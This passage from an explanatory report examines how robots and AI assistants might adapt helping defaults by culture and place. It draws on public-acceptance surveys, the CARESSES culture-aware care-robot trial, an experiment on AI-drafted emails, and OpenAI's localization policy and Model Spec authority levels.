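People also have to put up with robots that are not there to help them. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan about meeting an autonomous cleaning robot in public. Participants saw one picture of the robot, about a metre long and a metre high, and read a description of the encounter. They then rated their reactions from 1 to 7 and answered "Would you accept autonomous cleaning robots in your city?"

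| Rating | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 5.74 | 5.44 |
| Trust | 5.25 | 5.00 |
| Social norms | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| Fear | 2.21 | 2.77 |
| Physical threat | 2.52 | 3.27 |
| Emotional threat | 2.38 | 3.19 |

Germans were slightly more accepting, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Its p-value was 0.045, and when 21 ratings are compared, about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance.

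The Japanese averages for acceptance, trust, fear and threat are all closer than the German ones to 4, the middle of the scale. Japanese participants may have avoided extreme answers, as the Chinese participants in the survey about home robots may have done, but this probably does not explain the whole difference. Avoiding extremes should bring all the ratings closer to 4 by a similar proportion, yet the two threat ratings are about half as far from 4 as in Germany, while acceptance is only a sixth closer. Japanese participants therefore probably did find the robot more threatening than German participants did, though they still rated the threat as low.

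Zeng and colleagues also used a statistical method that looks for cause and effect in survey answers. In both countries, people accepted the robot more if they thought others approved of it. In Germany, usefulness and interest directly raised acceptance, and anger directly lowered it. In Japan, trust and surprise directly raised acceptance, and fear directly lowered it. The method infers cause and effect from patterns in answers people gave at a single sitting, so an experiment that changed people's trust or fear would be more convincing.

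The study included no questions about cameras or distance, so it cannot show whether Germans would let the robot watch them or come closer. It also does not show that people in Japan are wary of robots in general. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* cites comparisons in which people in Japan were more positive about robots in elder care than people in Ireland and Finland. In a separate Japanese survey, about 80% of users were willing to share personal data with home-care robots, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use*. People who welcome robots as carers for their relatives may still dislike encountering them in public.

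### Who chooses the settings

*From Rights to Rites* (Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 33 designers, developers and researchers who worked on Amazon Alexa, Google Nest and Microsoft's Azure IoT, a platform for connected devices. They were interviewed between February and April 2025, mostly in India and the United Kingdom. Participants described balancing "rights" (company policy, law and safety rules) against "rites" (the household's norms of care, privacy, hierarchy and respect).

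A recurring problem was that the same behaviour could come across as care or interference. The teams responded by adjusting its tone and timing and giving people ways to refuse. One participant recalled that nothing had broken technically, "but over releases the assistant started feeling pushy". Other participants treated a user's long silence as a sign of discomfort. A fall detector can't safely do that, because a user who has stopped answering may be annoyed, asleep or unconscious.

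The paper also repeats the claim that collectivists may welcome unasked help and individualists find it invasive, but its interviews do not test this. Vishwarupe and colleagues did not speak to households about their experiences or report separate findings for India and the United Kingdom. The study is better evidence of how product teams think about intrusion than of where people feel it.

Local law can shape a product as much as local manners do. *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams* (He, 2025) reports on interviews with 27 people who worked on smart-home products in China. They emphasised compliance with Chinese data laws, which typically put national security ahead of individual privacy. In the United States, Google has not offered its Nest cameras' face-recognition alerts in Illinois, where state law restricts the collection of face data without consent.

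Some home robots also let a person watch from elsewhere. When the company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it said an employee could see through the robot's cameras and steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. 1X said operators would need the owner's approval, and owners could blur people in the video and mark parts of the home off limits. It planned to deliver to American homes first, so the launch did not allow a comparison between countries.

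These controls belong to the owner, who may not be the person on camera. Despres and colleagues found that women and non-binary people had less control than men over the setup and privacy settings of smart-home devices, even when they used the devices most. A visiting nurse or cleaner usually has no access to the settings. The robot could at least show these workers a clear light whenever someone is watching remotely, and let them stop the video without asking the owner.

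## The CARESSES trial of robots adapted to culture

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers in Europe and Japan built a care robot that adapted its speech and gestures to an older person's culture, and tested it in care homes. The University of Genoa coordinated the project, called CARESSES (Culture-Aware Robots and Environmental Sensor Systems for Elderly Support), and the European Union and the Japanese government funded it. Residents who had a robot did better emotionally than those who had none, but the trial was too small to show whether cultural adaptation made any difference.

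The team used Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall made by SoftBank Robotics. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) explains that the robot would start from what is typical of a person's cultural group and adjust as it learned about the individual. In one scenario, written by nursing experts, it greets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot in Britain, with a hug. It then asks whether she would prefer to be called "Kyria Maria" (*kyria* is Greek for "Mrs"), and she says yes.

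### From national habits to one person's breakfast

The robot uses a database of foods, holidays, greetings, topics of conversation and tasks from many cultures. For each culture, every item has a "likeliness", the estimated probability that it applies to a person from that culture. Bruno, Menicatti and colleagues use five values in *Culturally-Competent Human-Robot Verbal Interaction*: 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. They chose this rough scale because precise statistics are rarely available, and estimated the values from published literature and websites.

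The system works in five steps:

1. The resident states which culture she identifies with, and the robot loads the values for that culture.
2. The robot favours greetings, topics and suggestions with high values.
3. It asks her directly whether a guess is right.
4. Her answer replaces the group's value in her personal profile, usually with 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".
5. The software adjusts its guesses about related habits.

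For example, ham for breakfast has a value of 0.4 for English people and miso soup has 0.1, so the robot asks Mrs Smith about ham first. If she says she never eats ham but loves miso soup, her profile changes to 0 for ham and 1 for miso soup, and her nationality no longer affects either value.

*Designing an Experimental and a Reference Robot* (Recchiuto, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019) includes a conversation that the software generated with a fictional Indian user. The robot says that in Hinduism good karma leads to a rewarding next birth, and asks, "Are you Hindu?" When he says he is, the robot talks about Hindu gods and the festival of Diwali, then asks whether he celebrates any festivals. He says he loves Diwali and describes houses decorated with candles and coloured lights. The robot replies, "I see, very interesting", and asks whether he would like to get some diyas, the small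 oil lamps people light at Diwali.

The robot may have learned less from this conversation than it seems. In the version that Bruno and colleagues describe, Pepper waits while a person talks freely but doesn't process what they say, and it updates the person's profile only from answers to direct questions.

### How one answer changes other guesses

The last step uses a Bayesian network, a model that updates linked probabilities as new evidence arrives. The network treats a person's culture as uncertain, even after they state it. In one test, the software gave a self-declared Italian an 80% chance of fitting the Italian profile and a 10% chance each for the German and Japanese profiles.

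Suppose she then says that she celebrates Pentecost Monday, a public holiday in Germany but not in Italy. Here are some invented likeliness values:

| Habit | Italian | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrates Pentecost Monday | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Eats ham for breakfast | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

Before her answer, the chance of a "yes" about Pentecost Monday was 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.115. The German profile contributed 0.07 of this, so her "yes" raises that profile's probability from 10% to 0.07 ÷ 0.115, or about 61%. It also raises the estimated chance that she eats ham for breakfast from 16% to 46%, without any mention of ham.

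In *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019) tested whether this method reduces the number of questions that need to be asked. They surveyed 124 Italians and 35 Germans online, using 122 questions about breakfast, sport, holidays and manners. They then ran the software on these answers, without a robot, and counted how many questions it took to find each person's "yes" answers.

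One version found half of them with less than half as many questions as were needed when asking in random order. It saved time by skipping follow-up questions, such as those about ham once someone had said she didn't eat breakfast. But people aren't always consistent, so skipping questions missed at least one "yes" for about two-thirds of participants.

Starting with the right nationality helped more with the Italians than with the Germans. The software did better than random order even when it started by assuming that an Italian or German was probably Japanese. For Germans living in Italy, starting with the Italian profile generally worked better than starting with the German one, so where they lived was a better guide than the nationality they declared.

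### Thirty-three residents in nine homes

The team planned to recruit 45 care-home residents, of whom 15 would identify as English, 15 as Indian and 15 as Japanese (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020, *The CARESSES study protocol*). *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 33 people, with an average age of 82, from eight homes in England and one in Japan. Fifteen were English and 15 Indian, but only three were Japanese.

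Staff nominated 134 residents, and 99 were eligible after screening. Forty-five agreed to take part, and the most common reason for declining was tiredness. Ten of the 45 dropped out before the tests began, and two more withdrew after one or two sessions.

The researchers randomly assigned residents to one of three groups, and these numbers completed the trial:

- Twelve had the culturally adapted robot.
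- Eleven had a comparison robot without the cultural starting assumptions.
- Ten had their usual care and no robot.

Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours each over two weeks, for a maximum of 18 hours, and could use the robot as little as they liked. They didn't know which version they had. They could chat with it, play games, listen to music, watch videos or call relatives. The robot turned to face them but didn't otherwise move around. The researchers left out medication reminders for ethical reasons.

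Designing the comparison robot was difficult because a supposedly neutral robot could easily reflect its designers' culture. To avoid this, Recchiuto and colleagues gave every topic an equal chance of coming up, whatever the resident's background. The comparison robot might therefore bow to an English resident and ask whether she liked sumo wrestling. Both robots adapted to individual answers in the second week, but only the culturally adapted one used an answer to revise its guesses about related interests.

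### What changed after two weeks

The researchers measured health and wellbeing with a standard questionnaire called the SF-36, and loneliness with a shorter one, before and after the two weeks. They also asked residents with a robot how culturally competent it seemed, after one week and again after two. These are the average scores at the first and last measurement:

| Measure | Adapted robot | Comparison robot | No robot |
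|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100, higher is better) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Overall mental health (0–100, higher is better) | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
| Loneliness (8–32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's perceived cultural competence (0–28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | Not asked |

Two comparisons between groups were statistically significant, both for emotional wellbeing. Residents with the adapted robot did better than those with no robot (p = 0.019), and so did the two robot groups combined (p = 0.031). Both effects were large. After adjusting for starting scores, the first comparison explained about 26% of the remaining variation in final scores, and the second about 15%. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or physical health.

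Most of the difference in emotional wellbeing came from a decline among residents without a robot. Their average score fell by 15 points, while that of residents with the adapted robot rose by six, which was not a significant increase. The group without a robot had only ten people, so one or two of them having a bad fortnight could have caused much of the fall. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some may have felt worse because they wanted a robot and knew that others had received one.

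The number of tests is another reason for caution. The researchers report 24 comparisons with the group that had no robot, covering 12 outcomes. Neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

*Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020), a press release from Middlesex University, one of the partners, presented the results as showing that such robots can improve mental health. The published paper offers only cautious support for that claim.

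### Cultural adaptation or simply having a robot?

Only a comparison between the two robots could show whether cultural adaptation helped, and there was no significant difference between them. Residents with the adapted robot finished 14 points higher on emotional wellbeing than those with the comparison robot, but they had started nine points higher.

The closest result was for how far emotional problems limited residents' usual activities. Scores improved slightly with the adapted robot and fell sharply with the comparison robot, but the difference between the groups just missed significance (p = 0.066). Papadopoulos and colleagues also mention a near-significant difference between the robots in overall mental health (p = 0.065), but their results table labels the same figures as a comparison of the adapted robot with no robot, so one of the two labels must be wrong.

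After two weeks, residents rated the adapted robot only 1.15 points higher for cultural competence on the 28-point scale. Because the groups were small, the 95% interval is wide, running from about two points in the comparison robot's favour to four in the adapted robot's favour. The researchers write that the adapted robot's ratings improved more overall during the second week, but its total score rose by 1.6 points, while the comparison robot's rose by 1.8.

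The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from cultural adaptation. In a simple comparison of groups this size, it had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 64 residents for each version of the robot. The team recruited about four people per home, so a trial of that size would need around 32 homes.

Even a clearly better result for the adapted robot would have been hard to interpret. It had a fuller database as well as the cultural starting assumptions, so residents might have preferred it simply because it had more to talk about. A better comparison would give both robots the same material and vary only their starting assumptions about culture.

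### Using the method for unasked help

The trial didn't test when a robot should step in to help, but the database includes estimates of which kinds of help people want. By these estimates, English people are more likely to want a reminder than help with prayer. In one demonstration, an actor played an Indian man named Kabir. Pepper offered to help Kabir choose his clothes, which the designers thought would be especially relevant in Indian culture, but he wasn't interested.

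Information about the individual can be a better reason to offer help. In another scripted scenario, an Indian woman called Mrs Chakrabarti gets up to pray. Pepper's records show that she has trouble walking, so it asks whether it may accompany her, an offer that would make sense in any country.

The same approach could set a helping default. In this invented example, a robot starts with a 70% estimate that a person in locale A wants unasked help, and 50% in locale B. It gives each estimate the weight of ten earlier observations, as if seven people out of ten had accepted help in A and five out of ten in B. The robot then makes ten offers to one person in each locale, and each person accepts three:

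- Locale A: (7 + 3) ÷ (10 + 10) = 50%
- Locale B: (5 + 3) ÷ (10 + 10) = 40%

The gap has halved from 20 percentage points to ten. If both people go on accepting 30% of offers, the estimates keep converging:

| Offers made | Estimate in A | Estimate in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 30 | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| 90 | 34% | 32% | 2 points |

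The weight the robot gives its starting estimates matters as much as the estimates themselves. With a weight of 100 observations, ten responses would move them only to 66% and 48%, while with a weight of two, the same responses would move them to 37% and 33%. The more people within a locale differ from one another, the less weight the starting estimate should have.

This method counts responses, whereas CARESSES usually treats one direct answer as final. One answer is enough to show that someone dislikes football, but a person may want help carrying a tray on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday.

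Starting from a local default can also keep the robot from learning that a person is an exception to it. Suppose the robot offers unasked help only when its estimate is at least 60%. In locale A, it starts offering and stops if the person refuses twice in a row, because the estimate falls to 7 ÷ 12, or 58%. In locale B, it never offers, so it gets no responses to learn from. If someone there would gladly accept every time, the robot never finds out that the default is wrong for her. It could avoid this by asking each new person how she feels about unasked help.

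### Does the robot encode stereotypes?

A common objection to systems like this is that they turn stereotypes into software. The designers reply that a stereotype assumes everyone in a group is like most of its members, while their robot uses what is true of most members as a first guess and then asks. Bruno and colleagues argue that a robot without any group knowledge would need a long, tedious setup or would work poorly until it had learned enough. They also include items from every culture in the database, so the robot can learn, for example, that an elderly Englishwoman sleeps on a tatami mat.

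This is a reasonable answer when the robot phrases its guess as a question, but a weaker one when it acts before asking. Mrs Christou can say she doesn't want to be called Kyria Maria, but she can't undo a hug. In Mrs Chakrabarti's scenario, Pepper infers from her sari that she is Indian and greets her with a namaste before she has said anything about her background.

In the trial, the adapted robot used group-level assumptions for the whole first week and began adapting to the individual only in the second. Residents could therefore spend up to nine of their 18 hours with a robot that treated them mainly as English, Indian or Japanese. Papadopoulos and colleagues think that full adaptation from the start would probably have produced better results.

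The group estimates may also be wrong. The designers based many of them on online descriptions of national habits, which could repeat stereotypes. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) reports that they also used Hofstede's country scores for some early scenarios and assumptions. Whether it is fair to judge a person by her group at all is a separate moral question.

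### Later versions

Researchers have since extended the conversation software. *Knowledge Triggering, Extraction and Storage via Human-Robot Verbal Interaction* (2021) describes a version with about 3,000 topics and more than 20,000 sentences, and explores how a robot can gain knowledge through conversation. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021) keeps the same cultural starting guesses but focuses on how the robot moves between topics.

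*Sustainable Cloud Services for Verbal Interaction with Embodied Agents* (2022) describes the user profiles in a cloud version of the system as "stereotype-free." That may become true of a profile once the user has answered enough questions, but many of its entries are still empty at the first meeting.

*Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (2022) proposes extending the method beyond culture to other kinds of diversity, again with group-level probabilities that the robot updates for each person. A robot could then base its first guess about a person on several of her groups, which might make the guess more accurate. But each extra group needs its own estimates, and a person may not want to tell a robot about every group she belongs to.

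## One default for every country: AI email drafts and OpenAI's localization policy

The CARESSES robot started from different assumptions for different cultures. Many companies instead sell one assistant worldwide with the same defaults, which may make its users behave more alike. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) measured this in an experiment, reported in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They gave Japanese and American workers the same AI-written drafts and recorded how much the workers' writing changed.

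### Three emails to the boss

The 86 Japanese and 89 American participants all had full-time jobs. Each wrote three emails to an imaginary supervisor, in Japanese or English. In one they asked for three days off at short notice for a friend's wedding, in another they objected to changing a project's methods halfway through, and in a third they turned down a new assignment. Participants wrote their first email without AI. For the other two, they could click "Generate Draft" and then edit the draft, ignore it or submit it unchanged.

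One of the two drafts was in a low-context style and the other in a high-context style, terms that come from the anthropologist Edward Hall. People in a low-context culture, such as the United States, tend to state what they mean outright, while people in a high-context culture, such as Japan, tend to leave more for the other person to infer. In the low-context draft about the wedding, the sender told the supervisor that missing it was "truly not an option for me". The high-context version contained five apologies, the last of them for "this selfish request".

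The researchers counted expressions that made an email less direct or less demanding, such as apologies, hedges and "would it be possible to". When writing without AI, Japanese participants used significantly more of these softening expressions than Americans did. This table shows how each group's emails changed when they used a draft:

| Participants | Style of draft | Change in softening expressions per 100 words | Share of the final email's words taken from the draft |
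|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | High-context | +0.23 | 90.4% |
| Japanese | Low-context | −3.70 | 86.9% |
| American | High-context | +4.90 | 93.7% |
| American | Low-context | −0.53 | 94.5% |

Sakai and colleagues don't report how many people submitted a draft unchanged. The share of words is only a rough substitute because it ignores deletions. Someone who cut half the draft and added nothing would still score 100%.

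Using the same draft made the two groups write more alike. The Japanese group used more softening expressions than the other group when writing alone, and this gap shrank by about 3.2 expressions per 100 words with the low-context draft and 4.7 with the high-context one.

### Why mismatched drafts changed more

Emails changed much more when the AI draft clashed with a group's usual style. The researchers conclude that AI has the most influence in these cases, but people kept so much of every draft that this result was almost inevitable.

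Suppose a Japanese writer normally uses ten softening expressions per 100 words and an American uses six. Both get a draft with six, keep 90% of it and write the rest in their own style. The Japanese writer's email ends up with 6.4, which is 3.6 fewer than usual, while the American's still has six, even though both relied on the draft equally.

Japanese participants kept slightly less of the mismatched draft than of the matching one, and Americans showed no significant difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people are more easily influenced by an unfamiliar style.

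Differences between individuals also nearly disappeared. According to the researchers' statistical model, if one person's unaided email had ten more softening expressions per 100 words than a compatriot's, their AI-assisted email would have only about 0.7 more. Some of this narrowing would probably have happened without AI, since someone who apologises unusually often in one email may write a more ordinary one next time. The researchers could have measured how much by collecting a second unaided email from each participant.

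Nationality was a mediocre predictor of which draft people found more natural. Among Japanese participants, 49% chose the high-context draft, 19% chose the low-context one and 23% found them equally natural. Among Americans, 22% chose the high-context draft, 30% chose the low-context one and 40% found them equally natural.

If an assistant gave everyone the draft that matched their nationality, 72% of the Japanese participants and 71% of the Americans would get one that felt at least as natural as the alternative. With the mismatched draft, the figures would be 42% and 63%. Matching would raise the share by 30 percentage points in the Japanese group but only eight in the American group.

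The experiment probably overstates how much AI changes ordinary office email. Sakai and colleagues chose drafts that differed as much as possible in style, and no real boss received the emails. They also analysed only people who had generated both drafts, which 97% of the Japanese participants did but only 64% of the Americans. Some Americans who generated neither draft said writing the email themselves felt more genuine, or that they didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

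### Language, country and choice of model

The drafts came from three language models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are older models, and OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Before choosing the drafts, the researchers had each model write nine emails from English prompts and nine from Japanese prompts. These are the average numbers of softening expressions per 100 words:

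| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.57 | 8.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.02 | 11.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.65 | 11.89 |

All three models wrote in a more high-context style when prompted in Japanese, so they had no single worldwide default for tone. The low-context drafts in the experiment all came from English prompts. A worker in Osaka who asks for an email in Japanese would probably get a draft closer to the local style than the mismatched one the Japanese participants saw.

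The choice of model mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more softening expressions when prompted in English than GPT-5.5 did when prompted in Japanese. An office could therefore change the tone of its email considerably by switching to another company's assistant.

Telling a model which country a person is in may have less effect than changing the language. Naming the country made no detectable difference in the smart-speaker study by Warin and colleagues. But that study measured disclosure and the email study measured tone, so their results can't be used to compare the two methods directly.

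Sakai and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 that found language models biased towards Western, and specifically American, culture. They also describe an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in which Indian and American participants wrote with AI autocomplete. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, and the Indians' writing became more American in style.

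The influence can also run the other way. In the email experiment, one American participant submitted an objection that began "Thank you for your hard work", a literal translation of a stock greeting between Japanese colleagues that sounds odd from an American employee to a boss. A worldwide default based on Japanese manners would make writing more uniform, just as an American one would.

### From an email to a dropped folder

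This evidence concerns text, and people may have less control over a robot's physical help. Participants in the email experiment requested a draft by clicking a button, and they could read and edit it before anyone else saw it. A man whose papers a robot has already picked up had no chance to request the help or change it first. A poor default could therefore affect him more than a poor draft affects an email writer.

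But he is also more likely to notice unwelcome help. If he wants to collect the papers himself, he can tell the robot to stop right away. Someone editing a fluent email may not notice that it is blunter than what she would have written.

The robot could still make helping more uniform by taking over some of it. Suppose people help with 80% of dropped folders in one town and 40% in another. Identical robots then take over half the cases in each town and help in 60% of them. The overall rates become 70% and 50%, so the gap has halved although nobody has changed their behaviour or beliefs.

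Sakai and colleagues suggest that people who receive AI-drafted emails could, over time, come to expect that style and adapt their own writing to it. In Bicchieri's terms, the software would have changed their empirical expectations. Managers in Osaka who received many blunt emails could conclude that their staff now preferred bluntness, even if every employee privately disliked it. Visitors who often saw a robot pick up papers might also expect less help from one another. Both are hypotheses. The email experiment lasted only one session and did not measure anyone's expectations.

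### What OpenAI lets a country change

Sakai and colleagues recommend that writing assistants adapt to each user's style, for example by asking about it at the start, using the locale setting or learning from the user's edits. They warn that automatic adaptation could lead to stereotyping.

In February 2026, OpenAI published its approach to localization, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. It explains that most countries can't develop the most advanced models themselves, and that many governments want a model adapted to their needs. OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporated the local curriculum and teaching methods, and was exploring pilots with other countries.

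A localized version may use local languages and accents, comply with local law and reflect cultural norms and values. But OpenAI rules out some changes everywhere:

- The models must not enable severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance.
- Nobody may use them to manipulate people, undermine their autonomy or weaken their participation in civic life.
- People's privacy in their dealings with AI must have protection.

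In its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, the company also promises easy access to reliable safety-critical information. Localization there may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. For instance, a history lesson for Estonian students could use local examples, but it could not omit events that embarrass the government merely because officials wanted them left out.

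If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it must state in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. ChatGPT must also identify any information added for a particular country. A student would learn from these notices that a paragraph was missing, but not that the assistant offered help less often in Estonia than in Spain. OpenAI also commits more broadly to being transparent when it adapts behaviour "in significant ways", but people could disagree about whether offering help less often in one country is significant.

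### The line at "guideline"

The detailed limits are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives every rule one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Who can override a rule at this level |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | Developers who build products on the model, and OpenAI |
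| User | Users too, but only with an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Users too, and hints from the context are enough |

Localization must not override a principle above the "guideline" level unless the law requires it. The important boundary is therefore between the bottom two rows, user-level rules and guidelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives tone and style as examples of guidelines, and truthfulness and objectivity as examples of user-level rules.

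A locale setting is only a hint about what a person wants. It can change ChatGPT's style, such as making it more formal in Japan, but it can't make ChatGPT take a national government's side in a dispute. A user could still explicitly ask for the best case for that side.

The exception for legal compliance could be large, because governments write the laws. However, the commitments on severe harm, manipulation and privacy apply to every deployment and have no such exception.

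The localization rule covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. The company encourages other developers to follow it but doesn't require them to. A manufacturer that built a lobby robot on an OpenAI model could therefore give it different helping defaults in Lima and Oslo, as long as the manufacturer followed the root and system rules and OpenAI's usage policies.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as they take more consequential actions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and reports that the "red-line principles" are unchanged. These include the rule on localization, so it still applies. Releasebot lists no later revision up to 24 November.

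Other changes could give local customs more influence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version adds a default on following relevant social norms and drops most of the detailed guidance on style, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. That makes it more important to distinguish a user's own preferences from those common in their country. Mowshowitz notes that the new guidance on context warns against overgeneralising. A model that followed it would not assume that someone writing from Tokyo wanted repeated apologies in every email.

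### Unasked help, emergency calls and privacy

OpenAI wrote these rules mainly for software, so applying them to a robot takes some interpretation. This is how they seem to apply to the three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | What a locale could change | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|
| Unasked help | How the assistant phrases an offer, and perhaps how readily it makes one | The need to limit and disclose side effects |
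| Emergencies | The phone number and the language | Easy access to safety-critical information |
| Privacy | Perhaps how much detail the assistant gives when others are listening | The commitment to protect privacy |

In September 2025, OpenAI added the two rules most relevant to unasked help. The first, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare to a consultant's contract, allows the assistant to act only within limits the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The second requires the assistant to limit and disclose irreversible actions, and to prefer actions it can undo.

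Under these rules, offering help is much easier to justify than giving it. A user can ignore ChatGPT if it asks whether she wants a reminder about an unpaid bill, but if it pays the bill, she may not get the money back. A company could probably vary the wording of the question by country, but not treat a locale setting as her agreement to the payment.

"Implicit" agreement is harder to identify. A guest who hands a robot his plate may have agreed to let it wash the plate if everyone there expects a helper to tidy up after a meal. Elsewhere, he may only want the robot to hold it. Local norms could affect what counts as agreement even if the rule is the same everywhere.

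In the October 2026 version, OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. The rule is still above the "guideline" level, so localization can't weaken it in ChatGPT. But explicit instructions from users or developers override user-level rules, so a robot maker could now tell the model to give less weight to side effects, which the earlier version didn't allow.

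Access to safety-critical information does not guarantee that anyone will call for help in an emergency. A user in Germany can get the emergency number, 112, from ChatGPT, but a man lying unconscious in a lobby can't read the answer or agree to a call. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should do nothing when two root-level principles conflict. Inaction is usually safe for a chatbot, but it could be fatal if a robot finds someone who has stopped breathing. The robot's manufacturer should therefore program the emergency call in advance instead of leaving the decision to the model.

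The commitment to privacy is fixed, but people can disagree about what violates it. In the smart-speaker study, Singaporeans and Germans preferred different medicine reminders when a friend or boss was present. A speaker could word its reminders differently in the two countries and still protect privacy in both, but Singaporeans' greater openness in other situations would not permit it to share their medical records.

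### Rules, character and testing

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also publishes a document it calls a constitution, describing how its models should behave. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October 2026 update widened the difference.

With a ranked list of rules, an outsider can check whether a localized product has changed something it should not have. But no list covers every custom, and a model with good judgement might cope better with a situation nobody foresaw, such as a guest who politely refuses help twice before accepting it. However, it would be harder to predict whether such a model would treat similar people in Lima and Oslo alike.

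Each document describes only what a company intends. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and in March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios to measure how well they do. A similar test could check localization by running identical scenarios with the locale set in turn to Estonia, Japan and Brazil. Differences in tone would be acceptable, but if the assistant paid a bill without permission in only one country, that would be a fault to fix.

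## Should a helping default vary by place? The arguments

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to pick up dropped papers unasked in Lima but wait for a request in Oslo. Her argument needs four premises:

1. People in the two cities want different things from a helper.
2. Knowing which city a person is in predicts what he wants well enough to be useful.
3. The robot has no better clue to what he wants.
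4. Following the local norm is morally acceptable.

All four are more plausible for dropped papers than for a heart attack, and even for dropped papers some are doubtful.

### What people want and where they are

There is little evidence that people's wishes about receiving help differ between places. Most studies covered helpers, and the main experiments on receiving unrequested help used students in the United States.

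People in different countries have different moral preferences on some subjects. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about whom to save in a car crash. How strongly people favoured the young over the old varied by country. But whom a person would save in a crash is weak evidence of whether he wants a robot to handle his papers.

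A person's wishes about human helpers may be a poor guide to what he wants from an assistive AI. In the puzzle experiment by San Martin and colleagues, participants were more open to unrequested help from a robot than from a person. A company that surveyed people in Lima and Oslo about helpful passers-by could therefore choose the wrong default for both cities.

Place may also be a poor predictor of what people want because people in the same country disagree. According to the persona study, values vary within a country by age and social position. Its method simulates several people from a country and adjusts a language model's answer less when they disagree. A robot maker could apply the same principle to real survey answers. A robot that assumes people want help with dropped papers would usually be right in a city where 95% of people do, but only slightly more often than chance in a city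 where 55% do.

A language model may also misrepresent a country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from older versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini with answers to the World Values Survey. The models' advice was too individualist for Nigeria and India but too collectivist for Japan. Japanese respondents scored 4.07 on the study's scale and Germans 3.38, with higher scores being more individualist. The researchers suspect that the models picked up traditional stereotypes of Japan from their training text. The survey answers they mention concern divorce, religion and authority, so they don't measure what Japanese people want from a robot. But an engineer who asked a model what people in each country want could end up with the same stereotypes.

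### Better clues than the country

If a man drops his papers and looks at a robot, that look is a better clue to whether he wants help than his country is. According to *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a review of robots that take the initiative, such robots already use gaze, distance and facial expression to judge whether someone is open to contact. A friend kneeling to gather the papers is another clue, although the review notes that researchers have mostly studied one person at a time and neglected groups.

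Knowing where it is could still help the robot interpret these clues. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that the link between facial expressions and emotions often depends on culture. The same smile might be an invitation in one city and a sign of embarrassment in another. A locale setting might therefore be more useful for interpreting facial expressions than for deciding whether to help.

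Some robots can also learn from a person's past. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) describes home robots that watch someone's routine and act without instructions, for example by anticipating a coffee at 8 a.m. A lobby robot, however, meets many visitors only once. The premise that it has no better clue is therefore most plausible for a stranger who hasn't yet reacted, and the stranger may react within a few seconds.

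### Relativism and universalism

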